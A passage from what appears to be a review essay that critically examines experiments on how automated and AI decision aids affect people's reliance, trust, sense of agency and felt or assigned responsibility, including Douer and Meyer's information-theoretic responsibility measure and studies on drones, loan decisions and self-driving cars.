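| Less able | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| More able | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| More able | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Less able, second experiment | Good | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Less able, second experiment | Good but overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

All three quantities moved in the same direction. Participants' behavior even matched the model's least obvious prediction, that poor judges should rely much less on a good aid if it weighs mistakes differently than they do. Only 51% of the items that the overcautious aid marked red were defective, so participants had to check for themselves.

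The theoretical and measured averages correlated at .98, but this overstates the fit because a correlation does not reflect differences in level or spread. The theoretical shares range from 12% to 87%, while the measured ones range only from 43% to 85%. The large gaps come from less able participants with a good aid, who kept about 45% of the decision when in theory they should have kept 12%.

Douer and Meyer conclude from the thresholds that these participants overestimated themselves, but the participants' ratings only partly support that. In the second experiment, they rated the good aid's ability to tell the items apart at 5.9 out of 7 and their own at 4.1. They knew the aid was better but may have underestimated the difference. Or they may have wanted to do the work themselves, like the participants in Beck's experiment who refused a machine they knew to be more accurate.

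The subjective ratings measured perceived reliance and contribution, not responsibility. Participants said how far they had used the aid's indications, whether they had relied on these more than on their own abilities, and whether they could have done as well without the aid. It is therefore not very surprising that the average ratings closely followed the measured shares (a correlation of .94).

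A separate statement mentioned responsibility directly: "When aided by this system, a human remains responsible for the classification process." Less able participants with the good aid gave it 4.3 on average, although they rated their own contribution at 2.5. Douer and Meyer treated this statement as a judgment of another person and, after normalising the two scales, concluded that participants judged others much as they judged themselves. The raw scores could also mean that people can think a person contributed little and still hold that person responsible.

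Participants' ratings of their own contribution depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on what they had actually done. Douer and Meyer estimated how much of the aid's effect on these ratings passed through participants' beliefs and how much through their behaviour. In the second experiment, the perceived ability of the aid accounted for about three quarters of the indirect effect, and participants' measured contribution accounted for most of the rest. But all the ratings came from one questionnaire, and participants who had just rated the aid highly may have felt obliged to say that they had relied on it.

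### Users and the people watching them

Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, repeated the task with 30 pairs of engineering students. One student in each pair classified the items while the other sat behind and watched, and they were not allowed to talk. All the users were less able, and each pair saw both the weak aid and the good one. For the third time, the users' measured shares were higher than the theoretical ones, at 81% compared with 69% for the weak aid and 49% compared with 12% for the good one.

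Both students then rated the user's contribution with the same three statements. Users gave themselves 4.5 with the weak aid and 2.5 with the good one. Observers gave them 4.2 and 3.1, about half as large a drop. When Douer and Meyer asked at the end which aid the user had relied on more, users said they had relied much more on the good aid (6.2 out of 7), while observers thought the difference was slight (5.0).

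Douer and Meyer compare this to the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain others' actions by their character and neglect their situation. They warn that managers may blame employees who were right to trust a machine. The experiment offers limited support for that, since observers did not rate the users' contribution higher overall and rated it slightly lower with the weak aid. Observers may have had less information. When a long rectangle appears with a red light and the user rejects the item, an observer cannot tell whether the user followed the rectangle or the light.

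The evidence that users blamed the tool was clearer. The weak aid was exactly as good as the users, but they rated its ability below their own, whether they used it before or after the good aid. Observers rated the weak aid 5.0 if they saw it first, but 3.6 if they had already seen the good one.

### Judging a single decision

A share describes a long series of decisions in which neither the person nor the aid changes much. After a disaster, investigators usually have to judge one decision. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) gives the example of the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to a trader's unauthorised deals in 2011. The bank had failed to act on a warning from its risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. Nobody can calculate an entropy from a single event, so Douer and Meyer propose two other measures.

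They illustrate both with an operator who must decide whether to accept a case as a signal or reject it as noise. Signals make up 20% of cases. An aid with a d′ of 2.0 reports a signal, but the operator, whose d′ is 1.5, sees strong signs of noise and rejects the case. It was a signal, and the penalty for the mistake is 20 points.

The probability of a signal was 72% based on the aid's report alone, 1% based on the operator's own observation alone, and 8% based on both. Using a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon distance, Douer and Meyer calculate that the combined estimate is 0.58 from the aid's estimate and 0.16 from the operator's. The operator's share of the information is 0.58/(0.58 + 0.16), or about 79%, even though the aid is generally more accurate.

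The other measure is how reasonable the action was, given everything the operator knew. Rejecting had an expected value of 7.6 points and accepting −8.4, so rejecting was fully reasonable. An inquiry could therefore find that the operator supplied most of the information behind a serious mistake but still acted reasonably.

Both measures have weaknesses. The 79% is calculated for an ideal operator who weighs the two sources correctly, so an operator who had stopped looking at the aid months earlier would get the same figure. The measure of reasonableness compares exponentials of the expected values, so it depends on the unit used for payoffs. In the example, accepting scores practically zero, but it scores 0.20 if one counts the same payoffs in tens of points. The unit does not change which of the two actions ranks higher, but the score itself means little.

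### What counts as a contribution

A loan officer who always does the opposite of what the model recommends has a share of 0, the same as one who always obeys, because in both cases the recommendations perfectly predict her decisions. An officer who follows 10% of the recommendations has the same share, 0.47, as one who follows 90%. Douer and Meyer describe a share of zero as the case in which the person fully complies with the system, but it can also mean that she always contradicts it. This doesn't affect the experiments, since sensible people don't systematically contradict a useful light. Still, the officer who always contradicts the model reverses every outcome, so it would be strange to say she had no part in the decisions.

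A more practical difficulty is that the share doesn't distinguish informed disagreement from random disagreement. One officer might overrule the model in the ten files out of a hundred where she has found a mistake, while another overrules it in ten files chosen on a whim. If their decisions to overrule are equally hard to predict from the recommendations, both officers have the same share, even though the first improves the bank's decisions and the second makes them worse. An officer who tosses a coin for each file has a share of 1. Some of the share that less able participants "kept" in the experiments may have come from this kind of inconsistency, for instance if they judged the same length differently on different trials. One therefore needs to look at accuracy as well as the share, and Douer and Meyer report how well each person and aid performed together.

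The formula also counts agreement as no contribution. An officer who studies every file and finds that the model is right each time has the same share, 0, as one who approves everything unread. Douer and Meyer state that the formula measures only the person's *unique* contribution, but the rest should not all be assigned to the aid. When the officer follows 90% of the recommendations, the model's output leaves 47% of the uncertainty about her decisions unresolved, and the same is true in reverse. The other 53% is common to both.

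*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted research in information theory, advises against dividing contributions between people and machines by percentage, partly because such a number "lacks a stable interpretation unless the quantity being measured is specified". Contributions can also depend on one another. For example, a person's reformulation of a problem may allow an AI to prove a step that the person's own proof then needs. ResQu specifies the quantity it measures, but it cannot separate contributions that depend on each other in this way.

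Another approach is based on whether a person's action made a difference. This "pivotality" measure equals 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's action became decisive. A member of a committee that votes 3–0 scores 1/2, because one other vote would have to change first. A loan officer with the final word always scores 1, even if she didn't read the file. Douer and Meyer rejected this measure because it applies to a known set of actions and cannot average over the uncertain cases that a system will encounter in future. Unlike ResQu, however, it takes into account that the officer could have stopped the letter.

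### A share of zero and blame

Observers seem to care a lot about what a person could have stopped. Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles in their hacking story so that the AI gave the instructions and a person carried them out. Participants still judged the person to be more of a cause and more to blame than the AI. When the AI asked only for money and the person chose to hack, participants rated the person's blame at 94 out of 100 and the AI's at 25. Whether a small causal share should excuse someone is a moral question, and measuring that share with entropy does not answer it.

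*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) found a similar conflict in an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that one of the factory's 30 milk containers is empty, the control-room operator flushes it with detergent. About once a month a sensor fails, and the flush ruins the milk. Because real alerts are so common, an alert is right 99.975% of the time. Operators can also try to remember when they last filled the container, and estimate that they are right about 90% of the time. Even if an operator remembers the container as full, there is a 99.8% chance after an alert that it is empty.

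Ruining a container of milk costs about 5,040 shekels on average, and walking over to check an empty one costs 750 in lost production. When an operator suspects a false alert, the expected cost is about 11 shekels for flushing and about 748 for checking. The best operator always flushes, so their share of the decision is zero.

Douer and colleagues then described to five employees a case in which an operator had acted on a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought the person in the case bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the person fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar answers. Five opinions are too few to show a general tendency, and the researchers call them anecdotal.

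The supervisor's reason is good, though. In the story, the operator could have called the shift manager, who had filled that container half an hour earlier. The calculation included only two options, flushing the container or walking over to it. If a call costs less than 11 shekels and establishes whether the alert is right, the best operator would call whenever an alert seemed doubtful, and the operator's share would no longer be zero.

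## Whether trusting the aid moves responsibility onto it

In the ResQu model, trust affects a person's share of a decision only through reliance. People's own judgments of responsibility may depend on trust in other ways. Suppose two loan officers each follow the bank's AI model and wrongly refuse an applicant. One trusted the model and the other had doubts. They may differ in how responsible they feel or how much they blame the model.

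Trust could make people feel less responsible by changing what they do. An officer who trusts the model follows it more often and checks fewer files, so she may attribute a wrong refusal mostly to the model. Checking less could also make her feel more responsible, if she later blames herself for never opening the file.

Alternatively, people may blame a trusted aid more when it fails because it has let them down. Philosophers often distinguish trust from mere reliance on these grounds. In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) give the example of a person who can rely on a sprinkler or a neighbour to water a lawn but, on the usual philosophical view, can trust only the neighbour. If the lawn dries out, it makes sense to resent the neighbour but not the sprinkler. An officer who trusts an AI model as she would trust a neighbour should therefore blame it more if it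 fails than an officer who expected it to fail.

Distrusting the aid could also make people blame themselves. An officer who follows a model she distrusts acts against her judgment, while a colleague who trusts it can say she had good reason to follow it.

Either self-reproach or reduced checking could leave the doubtful officer feeling more responsible than the trusting one, so a correlation between trust and felt responsibility would not show which explanation is correct. Felt responsibility may also affect trust, rather than the other way round. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who felt more responsible for an algorithm's outcome were less likely to use it.

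### Patients advised by a physician or a computer

In *Do patients trust computers?*, an early study that measured both trust and felt responsibility, Promberger and Baron (2006) asked participants to decide whether to have an operation in a series of medical scenarios. The recommendation came from either a physician or a computer program, and participants followed the physician more often. They said they would feel less responsible if they followed a recommendation than if they decided against it, and this effect was stronger for the physician's recommendation. In a second study, participants trusted the physician more to make a good recommendation and were more eager to make the decision themselves when the advice came from a computer.

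These results fit the idea that a trusted adviser relieves people of more responsibility. But Promberger and Baron compared a physician with a program, and the two differ in more than how much people trust them. A physician can explain a recommendation, apologise for it and be sued over it, and any of these might make it easier to share responsibility with a physician than with a program. Rieger and colleagues' experiments have the same problem. Their participants rated a human colleague higher than a machine on both trust and taking responsibility, but we can't tell whether one caused the other.

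Promberger and Baron also found that the difference in felt responsibility between following and rejecting advice partly explained why participants preferred to follow the physician. This suggests that people sometimes rely on an adviser because they expect to feel less responsible. Participants were predicting their feelings before any outcome, so the study can't show whom patients would blame after a failed operation.

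Comparisons of trusted and distrusted aids can mix up the effect of trust with the effect of following advice, because people may follow a trusted aid more often. For example, loan officers might rate their responsibility at 40 out of 100 when they follow a model and 80 when they overrule it, whether or not they trust it. If 90% follow a trusted model and 30% follow a distrusted one, the average ratings will be 44 and 68. A researcher who compared only these averages would conclude that trust lowers felt responsibility by 24 points, even though officers who made the same choice gave the same rating regardless of trust.

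People still seem to trust medical advice from a physician more. MDLinx's *Study shows people place little trust in medical advice* describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 participants received identical advice and trusted it less if they believed AI was involved, even if they believed a doctor had made the recommendation with the AI's help. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* reports another experiment, in which an AI system's second opinion affected how patients saw a doctor's advice. These experiments update Promberger and Baron's findings about trust, but not their findings about responsibility.

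### Moral trust and trust in capability

Tolmeijer and colleagues measured trust, reliance and responsibility in one experiment. Their 428 participants played drone operators in a computer simulation. Some had to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory, and others had to shoot down a terrorist's drone before it reached a football stadium.

Each decision had three options. In one rescue problem, for example, participants could go where they had an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87, or a 48% chance of saving 92. The first option was the most likely to succeed but would save only about 28 people on average, compared with about 44 for either of the others. An expert favoured one of the options, and participants had 30 seconds to decide. They made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI, in random order. The expert advised some participants,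 while for others it made the decision and they could veto it.

After each set of four decisions, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they held themselves and the expert "morally responsible for the collateral damage". When the expert was the AI, they also rated its programmer and its seller. At the end of the experiment, they rated their trust in both experts on a questionnaire that separates trust in an agent's capability from moral trust, which covers qualities such as sincerity and integrity.

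| | Human expert | AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in capability | 5.15 | 5.66 |
| Moral trust | 5.00 | 4.46 |
| Overall trust | 5.11 | 5.36 |
| Responsibility of the expert | 4.39 | 2.64 |
| Responsibility of the programmer | not asked | 3.69 |
| Responsibility of the seller | not asked | 3.81 |
| Expert's choices rejected, average of four decisions | 47% | 46% |

Participants trusted the AI more than the human expert overall, but they assigned it much less responsibility. This is the opposite of what would happen if people passed responsibility to whichever expert they trusted more. Participants also felt equally responsible themselves with either expert.

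Moral trust does match the pattern, since participants had more of it in the human expert and also held the human more responsible. But both results may have arisen because participants thought a machine cannot be sincere or deserve blame. Participants could mark a questionnaire item as not fitting, and on average 121 did so for a moral item about the AI, compared with 45 for a moral item about the human. The moral trust scores leave out items marked this way, so they reflect only the views of participants who thought the questions made sense.

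Comparing two experts is also an indirect way to study the effect of trust. It would be more informative to know whether participants who trusted the AI more than others did also held it more responsible, or felt less responsible themselves. Tolmeijer and colleagues do not report these correlations, but anyone could calculate them from their published data.

They conclude that part of the responsibility shifts to the programmer and the seller when an AI replaces a human expert. Participants did rate those two parties as more responsible than the AI, but nobody asked them about the people behind the human expert, such as an employer or an instructor, who might have received similar ratings. The questions about the programmer and the seller may also have affected how participants rated themselves. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to their hacking story, ratings of the user fell. A similar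 drop here could have hidden a rise in how responsible participants felt with the AI.

The reliance results are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Participants rejected the AI's choice slightly more often than the human's in the first two decisions and slightly less often in the last two (39% against 46%, then 38% against 43%). Over all four decisions, the rates were almost the same. Greater trust in the AI's capability therefore did not lead to much more reliance on it.

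Tolmeijer and colleagues also found that whether the expert advised or decided had no significant effect on trust, felt responsibility or the responsibility of either expert. The effect on reliance was not quite significant (p = .068). The only significant effect was on the programmer's responsibility, but the two averages they report for it are almost identical (3.69 and 3.7).

This null result is weak evidence about control in general, because participants had the final say in both conditions. The expert's choice stood unless they picked another option. All participants were told during training that they were ultimately responsible, which may also explain why they felt equally responsible with either expert.

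Nor did the experiment test whether people blame a trusted aid for letting them down. The researchers deliberately avoided bad advice, so neither expert clearly failed. They also measured trust only after participants had assigned responsibility, which means that the earlier answers could have influenced the later ones. (People may also adjust their trust afterwards to justify having left a decision to the aid.)

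### Drivers who trust the car

The strongest claim that trust weakens responsibility comes from research on self-driving cars. Titah (2024), in *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, borrows the philosopher Hans Jonas's distinction between legal and moral responsibility and a *sense* of responsibility, which means thinking ahead about how one's actions will affect oneself and others. Titah reports that people who trusted an autonomous driving system more were less likely to stay aware of their surroundings, which they would need to do to retake control in an emergency. Their sense of agency, or feeling of being in control of events, did not significantly influence whether they intended to retake control. Titah therefore expects many users to "shun responsibility to intervene".

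Staying alert is part of behaving responsibly, but it is different from feeling responsible for an outcome. A driver can stop watching the road and still accept full blame for a crash. Titah's respondents generally said they accepted responsibility when operating such a vehicle.

A survey in a doctoral thesis that Titah co-supervised probably comes from the same research. Tkiouat (2024), in *The Attentional Cost of IT Interference and Delegation*, analysed answers from 1,665 drivers in Quebec whose cars could adjust their own speed and keep in lane. Drivers who trusted the system more were more likely to use it at night, in poor visibility or regardless of conditions (standardised coefficient .45, where 0 would mean no relationship). They were also slightly more likely to use it when sleepy, tired or unable to concentrate (.12).

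Yet these trusting drivers reported more awareness of the situation (.39), the reverse of what Titah describes. This is probably because the survey asked drivers to rate their own awareness. Those who trusted the car more said the situation was more familiar and less demanding, and that they had more attention to spare. These answers all raise the awareness score, but a complacent driver could give them too. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* describes an experiment in which drivers reported higher awareness when the car was driving itself, but recognised hazards less well and travelled further before reacting to them.

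Awareness may also increase trust. Petersen, Robert and colleagues, in *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), varied how much information a simulated car gave its 30 drivers. Each driver tried a version that gave no information, one that announced what was ahead, and one that also told the driver whether to act. The information increased their trust. A survey that measures trust and awareness at the same time can't separate this effect from the one that Titah proposes.

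Tkiouat measured sense of agency by asking drivers how far they caused the car's manoeuvres and how much they controlled its movements. These questions are closer to causal responsibility than to blame. Drivers with a stronger sense of agency were slightly less likely to use the system when inattentive (−.10). The analysis did not test whether trusting the system weakened drivers' sense of agency, and it did not concern any particular outcome, such as a crash.

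A driver's readiness to retake control depends on more than trust. In a simulator experiment, Tkiouat had some drivers watch the road passively for long periods, while others had shorter periods that ended with a request to take over. When both groups later received similar requests, the drivers who were used to taking over responded faster and spent more time looking at the road. A slow response may therefore come from what drivers have learned to expect, even if they don't trust the car much.

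Trust may even speed up a response, depending on what the driver trusts. Tkiouat cites earlier research in which drivers who trusted an automated system more took longer to respond to its requests and were more likely to crash. But *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (2023) reports faster takeovers when the in-car agent was more reliable. Drivers may see little need to hurry if they trust the car to drive, but act at once on a warning they trust.

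### Separating trust from reliance

Several recent studies measure parts of the path from trust to responsibility. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests whether the trust people report after one decision predicts whether they accept an AI's recommendation in the next. Its hypotheses are that people with high trust will accept too many wrong recommendations and those with low trust will reject too many correct ones. Trust is measured before the behaviour it is supposed to explain, but that behaviour is reliance, not the assignment of responsibility.

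*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI assistant corrected a human academic adviser, and participants rated their trust in the adviser, the assistant and the two as a team. Based on these ratings, the paper suggests that participants continued to hold the adviser responsible, but it recommends that future studies ask about responsibility directly. Inferring responsibility from trust is risky, because Tolmeijer's participants trusted the AI more overall and held it less responsible. The assistant's corrections were also always right, so the experiment could not show whom people blame when a trusted AI is wrong.

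*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), which concerns people who report illegal online content with the help of an AI, uses a questionnaire with separate items on feeling in control, feeling responsible for the outcomes and "just following the AI suggestions". Researchers can at least use such items to compare people who report the same degree of reliance. *Examining Drivers' Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) measured both trust and sense of agency in 33 drivers, but it examined the transfer of control between driver and car.

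Douer and Meyer's factory experiments came closest to varying trust, because they varied how good the aid was. Less able participants felt that they contributed less with the good aid than with the weak one. But they also relied on the good aid much more, so they may have felt that way simply because they did contribute less.

None of these studies varies trust while keeping both reliance and the outcome the same. An experiment that did so would first need a way to change trust alone. It could give every loan officer a model with the same record, for example 18 correct recommendations in 20 practice files, and vary when the two mistakes occur. Research cited by Tolmeijer and colleagues suggests that early mistakes reduce reliance more than later ones. The officers would rate their trust after the practice files, before they knew how the real decision had turned out. Telling some officers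 that the model is right 95% of the time and others that it is right 70% of the time would be a less clean test, because it would also change how reasonable it is to follow the model. An officer who followed the more accurate model would have a better excuse, however much she trusted it.

Keeping reliance the same in both groups is harder. If the researchers forced every officer to follow the model, they would take away the officers' choice, which could itself make them feel less responsible. If they let the officers choose and studied only those who followed the model, they would be comparing different kinds of people, since an officer who follows a model she distrusts may be unusually careless or in a hurry. One compromise is to pay everyone the same small bonus for accepting the recommendation, so that nearly all of them accept it by choice. The bonus would give them an extra excuse, but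 the same one in both groups. All the officers would also need to see the same documents for the same length of time, so that those who trusted the model could not check less.

This problem is easier to solve when studying observers, because researchers could write a story in which an officer follows the model and vary only whether she trusted it. This would show how trust affects the blame observers assign, but it would not measure how responsible people feel for their own decisions.

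The researchers would then tell a random half of the officers in each group that their refusal was wrong and the other half that it was right. If trust lowers felt responsibility only because people follow the aid more and check it less, the trusting and distrustful officers should feel equally responsible, since they behaved the same way. If people resent a trusted aid when it is wrong, the trusting officers should blame the model more after a wrong refusal. If people blame themselves for ignoring their doubts, the distrustful officers should feel more responsible after a wrong refusal.

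Resentment and self-reproach could both occur, so the officers should rate themselves and the model on separate scales. If they instead divided a fixed amount of responsibility between themselves and the model, the two effects would look the same.

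## How loss of choice and control lowers felt responsibility

People judge their part in an outcome partly by asking what would have happened if they had acted differently. If the loan officer could have overruled the model's refusal, her decision to approve it made a difference to the applicant. If the software only lets her click "approve", the bank would have refused the applicant whatever she thought, so her click looks like a formality.

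An aid can weaken the link between a person's act and the outcome by removing options, or by making the choice and leaving the person to approve it. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, gives the example of the US Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war and killed three airmen. Its operators had ten seconds to veto what the computer proposed. Experiments suggest that people with so little control feel less responsible, but the results differ on how much choice a person has to lose before this happens.

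### When only one action is left

In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, each of the 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos from the self-flying drone. Towards the end of each video a problem arose, such as strong wind, a broken camera or an obstacle. Ten seconds later six actions appeared, including flying higher and landing immediately, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one. Some participants could select any of the six, while others could select only the four, two or one that the simulated AI system had left available.

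In the first nine videos of the study in *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), exactly one action saved the drone, and the system always let participants choose it. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had a failure to judge. They then rated how responsible they, the system and the developer were for the crash.

Participants with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the latter three groups did not differ significantly. Perceived causality and knowledge also varied with the number of options. The causality questions included "I could have prevented the drone from crashing", and the knowledge questions asked whether participants could have foreseen the crash and understood it. Faas and colleagues write that people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link to the crash. For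 these two measures they report only an overall test across the four groups, which cannot show whether the ratings dropped between two options and one or between higher numbers of options.

The paper gives plots and significance tests but no average ratings. Based on a rough conversion of the tests into effect sizes, the number of options accounts for about 36% of the variation in participants' ranked ratings of their own responsibility, 21% of the variation for causality and 7% for knowledge. Losing the choice therefore seems to have affected people's sense of what they could have done more than their sense of what they knew.

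No participant could have saved the tenth drone, whether they had six options or one, so the groups differed only in how much control they seemed to have over that crash. By then, however, participants with one option had saved nearly every drone, while many of the others had already crashed some by choosing badly. Someone who has made mistakes in earlier rounds has reason to suspect another one when the tenth drone crashes, so those mistakes may explain part of the difference in felt responsibility.

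Felt responsibility did not follow the person's causal share as Douer and Meyer's ResQu model would calculate it. If participants spread their choices evenly over the six actions, the entropy is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. When the system leaves four actions, at most 2 bits remain, so the participant's share is at most 77%. With two actions it is at most 39%, and with one it is zero. Going from six options to two therefore removes most of a person's contribution, yet participants with two options did not feel significantly less responsible. They may have considered whether they had a choice at all, not how many options they had. However, with fewer than 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small, gradual decline.

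The paper is inconsistent about whether participants' judgments of the AI changed. According to its abstract, judgments about the AI and its developer "did not change between conditions". The results section reports no significant differences for the developer, but a significant difference in the system's responsibility between participants with one option and those with six (p < .02). It reports that the judgments "varied more" with one option, which leaves unclear whether participants held the system more or less responsible. By the same conversion as before, the number of options accounts for only about 4% of the variation in these ratings. In either case, participants did not attribute to the AI most of the responsibility they no longer felt themselves.

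Removing the choice also improved performance. Participants with one option saved more drones and decided faster than everyone else, while those with two options were not significantly more accurate than those with six. In this task, then, the system helped only when it left the person with nothing to decide. (Rejecting every action could not save the drone, and a choice that exists in form only raises a moral problem of its own.)

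People may need time to notice that they have no say. Participants also rated their autonomy, with statements such as "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently." After the first video, those with one option scored 0.2 to 0.5 points lower than the other groups on the seven-point scale. After the last video, they scored 0.5 to 0.9 points lower. They also came to find the work less meaningful. Faas and colleagues asked about responsibility only once, at the end, so felt responsibility may also have declined gradually, or it may have dropped at once.

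Outside the laboratory, people sometimes take back control. *Give Me a Choice* cites a case study by Strich and others of loan officers whose main job had become entering data into an AI system and passing on its decisions. The officers began to manipulate the data to influence the results. An officer who does this helps determine decisions that the bank believes the model made.

### Observers and the reviewer's role

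Observers also hold a person less responsible when the AI does more. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026), 300 adults each read one of three versions of a story about a legal decision. In every version, the decision gave too little weight to mitigating information and turned out to be inappropriate. In the first, the AI only searched for and organised documents, and a human reviewer assessed the evidence alone. In the second, the AI made a recommendation with reasons, which the reviewer could check, revise or reject. In the third, the AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result.

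| Average rating (1–7) | AI organises documents | AI recommends | AI does most of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the reviewer | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.87 |
| Responsibility of the AI | 1.99 | 3.22 | 4.76 |
| Reviewer's control | 5.07 | 3.94 | 3.32 |
| Trust in the AI | 3.15 | 3.52 | 3.73 |

Participants rated the reviewer and the AI on separate scales. Each responsibility score is the average of their answers about blame, accountability, legal responsibility and the duty to prevent errors.

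The experiment cannot show that loss of control caused the change in ratings. From one version to the next, the AI did more and the reviewer had less authority and fewer chances to step in, and any of these differences could have affected them. To isolate the effect of control, researchers would have to keep the AI's work the same, for instance a full analysis with a recommendation, and tell only half the readers that the reviewer was free to reject the recommendation.

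Loss of control may not have been the main cause. In the second version, the reviewer could still reject the recommendation and so kept the final choice, but the reviewer's responsibility was 1.12 points lower than in the first. It fell by only another 0.57 points in the third version, where the reviewer lost most of that authority. Observers may have cared about who did the work as well as who made the final choice. If so, they used a different standard from Faas and colleagues' participants, who felt about as responsible with two options as with six.

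Liu and Li tried to measure the role of control statistically. They asked participants whether the reviewer could inspect, correct or override the AI's output, and whether the decision seemed to be the reviewer's own, which they call psychological ownership. But the stories had just told participants what the reviewer could do, so participants may have done little more than repeat this when they rated control. The estimates also depend on which perception is assumed to come first. The reviewer's responsibility fell by 1.69 points between the first and third versions. Control alone accounts for 0.17 of those points in a model where ownership shapes perceived control, and 0.52 in a model where control shapes ownership. Both models fit the data equally well, and Liu and Li treat them as exploratory.

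The trust ratings have a similar limit, because participants gave them after reading the story. They can show how the three versions affected trust. People trusted the AI most when it had done most of the analysis, even though it had then contributed most to a bad decision. But the ratings cannot show whether trust changed how people assigned responsibility. In the whole sample, people who trusted the AI more held the reviewer slightly less responsible (a correlation of −.23) and the AI more responsible (.33), but which version they read had affected all three ratings.

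Comparing only people who read the same version removes that influence. Within versions, the published figures imply that trust in the AI had a correlation of about −.08 with blame for the reviewer, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and about .20 with blame for the AI. People who trusted the AI more therefore blamed it slightly more, but did little to excuse the reviewer. This would fit resentment of a trusted aid that fails. It would fit equally well if some people see AI as a capable agent and therefore both trust it and hold it responsible.

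### The sense of agency

Another line of research on lost control concerns the sense of agency, the feeling of control that Tkiouat asked drivers about, and mostly leaves responsibility aside. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) distinguishes a feeling of agency from a judgement of agency. People seldom notice the feeling, which accompanies an action. They make the judgement afterwards, when they consider whether they caused something.

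Researchers measure the judgement by asking for a rating, and the feeling through a distortion in how people perceive time. When people press a key and a tone follows, the two events seem closer together than they are. After an involuntary movement, the effect disappears or reverses. Patrick Haggard and others reported this "intentional binding" in 2002. Researchers treat a shorter estimate of the interval as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

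*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) extended the method from simple key presses to automation. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory supervised a simulated aircraft and steered it around other traffic. With the least automation, they chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. As automation increased, the system took over these steps one at a time, in the same order. After each manoeuvre, participants estimated the time between the button press and a message saying whether the conflict was resolved. After every nine manoeuvres they rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused them.

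Each increase in automation lengthened the estimates and lowered the ratings. The comparisons where participants still pressed the button are the most informative, because the final act was the same. In these, the interval seemed longer when the system had chosen the heading, which suggests that the sense of control comes from making the choice as well as carrying it out. The effect was absent at the shortest delay, 0.75 seconds. The highest level of automation is harder to compare with the rest, because participants pressed nothing and had to time the interval from a light and a sound.

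Berberian and colleagues found that the two measures moved together closely, but they diverged in later work. In Didion and colleagues' second experiment, 50 people guided a cartoon ghost towards points and away from penalties. In some rounds they pressed a left or right arrow, the computer repeated the direction aloud, and the ghost moved. In others they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

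Participants perceived the interval between the key press and the computer's voice as shorter than it was, which indicates a feeling of agency over the computer's response. They showed no such effect for the interval between the voice and the ghost's movement. Choosing the direction made no difference to either result, but it made a large difference to their judgements. Participants mostly said that they had caused the movement when they had picked the direction and mostly denied it when the computer had, whether the ghost won or lost points. The computer carried out instructions and gave no advice, but the result shows that a person can judge "I did that" without the feeling that binding is supposed to detect.

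Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) found in *Fire! Do Not Fire!* that felt responsibility and binding can also diverge. In their study, 31 cadets at the Belgian military academy played drone operators who looked at a radar grid and decided whether to attack an enemy. In the difficult cases, five allies would die if the cadet held fire, but an attack might kill allies nearby. With 20 allies at a 40% risk of death, for example, an attack would kill eight on average.

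At first the computer only marked the danger zone around the enemy. In another block of trials it also showed the level of risk on a scale, and in another it gave a yes-or-no recommendation. On a scale from −100 to 100, the cadets rated their responsibility for their decisions at 84 with the basic display, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. The last two ratings are both lower than the first but do not differ significantly from each other. Binding did not change significantly with the level of assistance.

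Moreover, binding was weaker in the difficult cases than in the easy ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. If binding measured responsibility, this result would mean that the cadets felt least responsible when their own side's lives depended on their choice. The time estimates probably reflect something narrower about acting and perceiving. As a further limit, *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that binding reflected people's sense of agency when they acted with another person but not with a computer.

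Sense of agency and felt responsibility also differ in everyday life. A bank manager who never opened an applicant's file has no sense of having refused the applicant, but may accept responsibility because they chose the model. Someone whose hand slips on the keyboard may know that they caused an error but not consider it a serious fault. A weaker sense of agency can be one reason people feel less responsible, but researchers have to ask them about responsibility to find out.

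### Losing responsibility without losing options

In the drone experiment, the cadets' felt responsibility fell by 25 points even though the computer never disabled the attack button. This conflicts with the simplest reading of the experiment, that people feel responsible as long as they have a real choice. The cadets' behaviour hardly changed. They picked the option with the lowest expected losses 94% of the time with the basic display and 96% with the recommendation.

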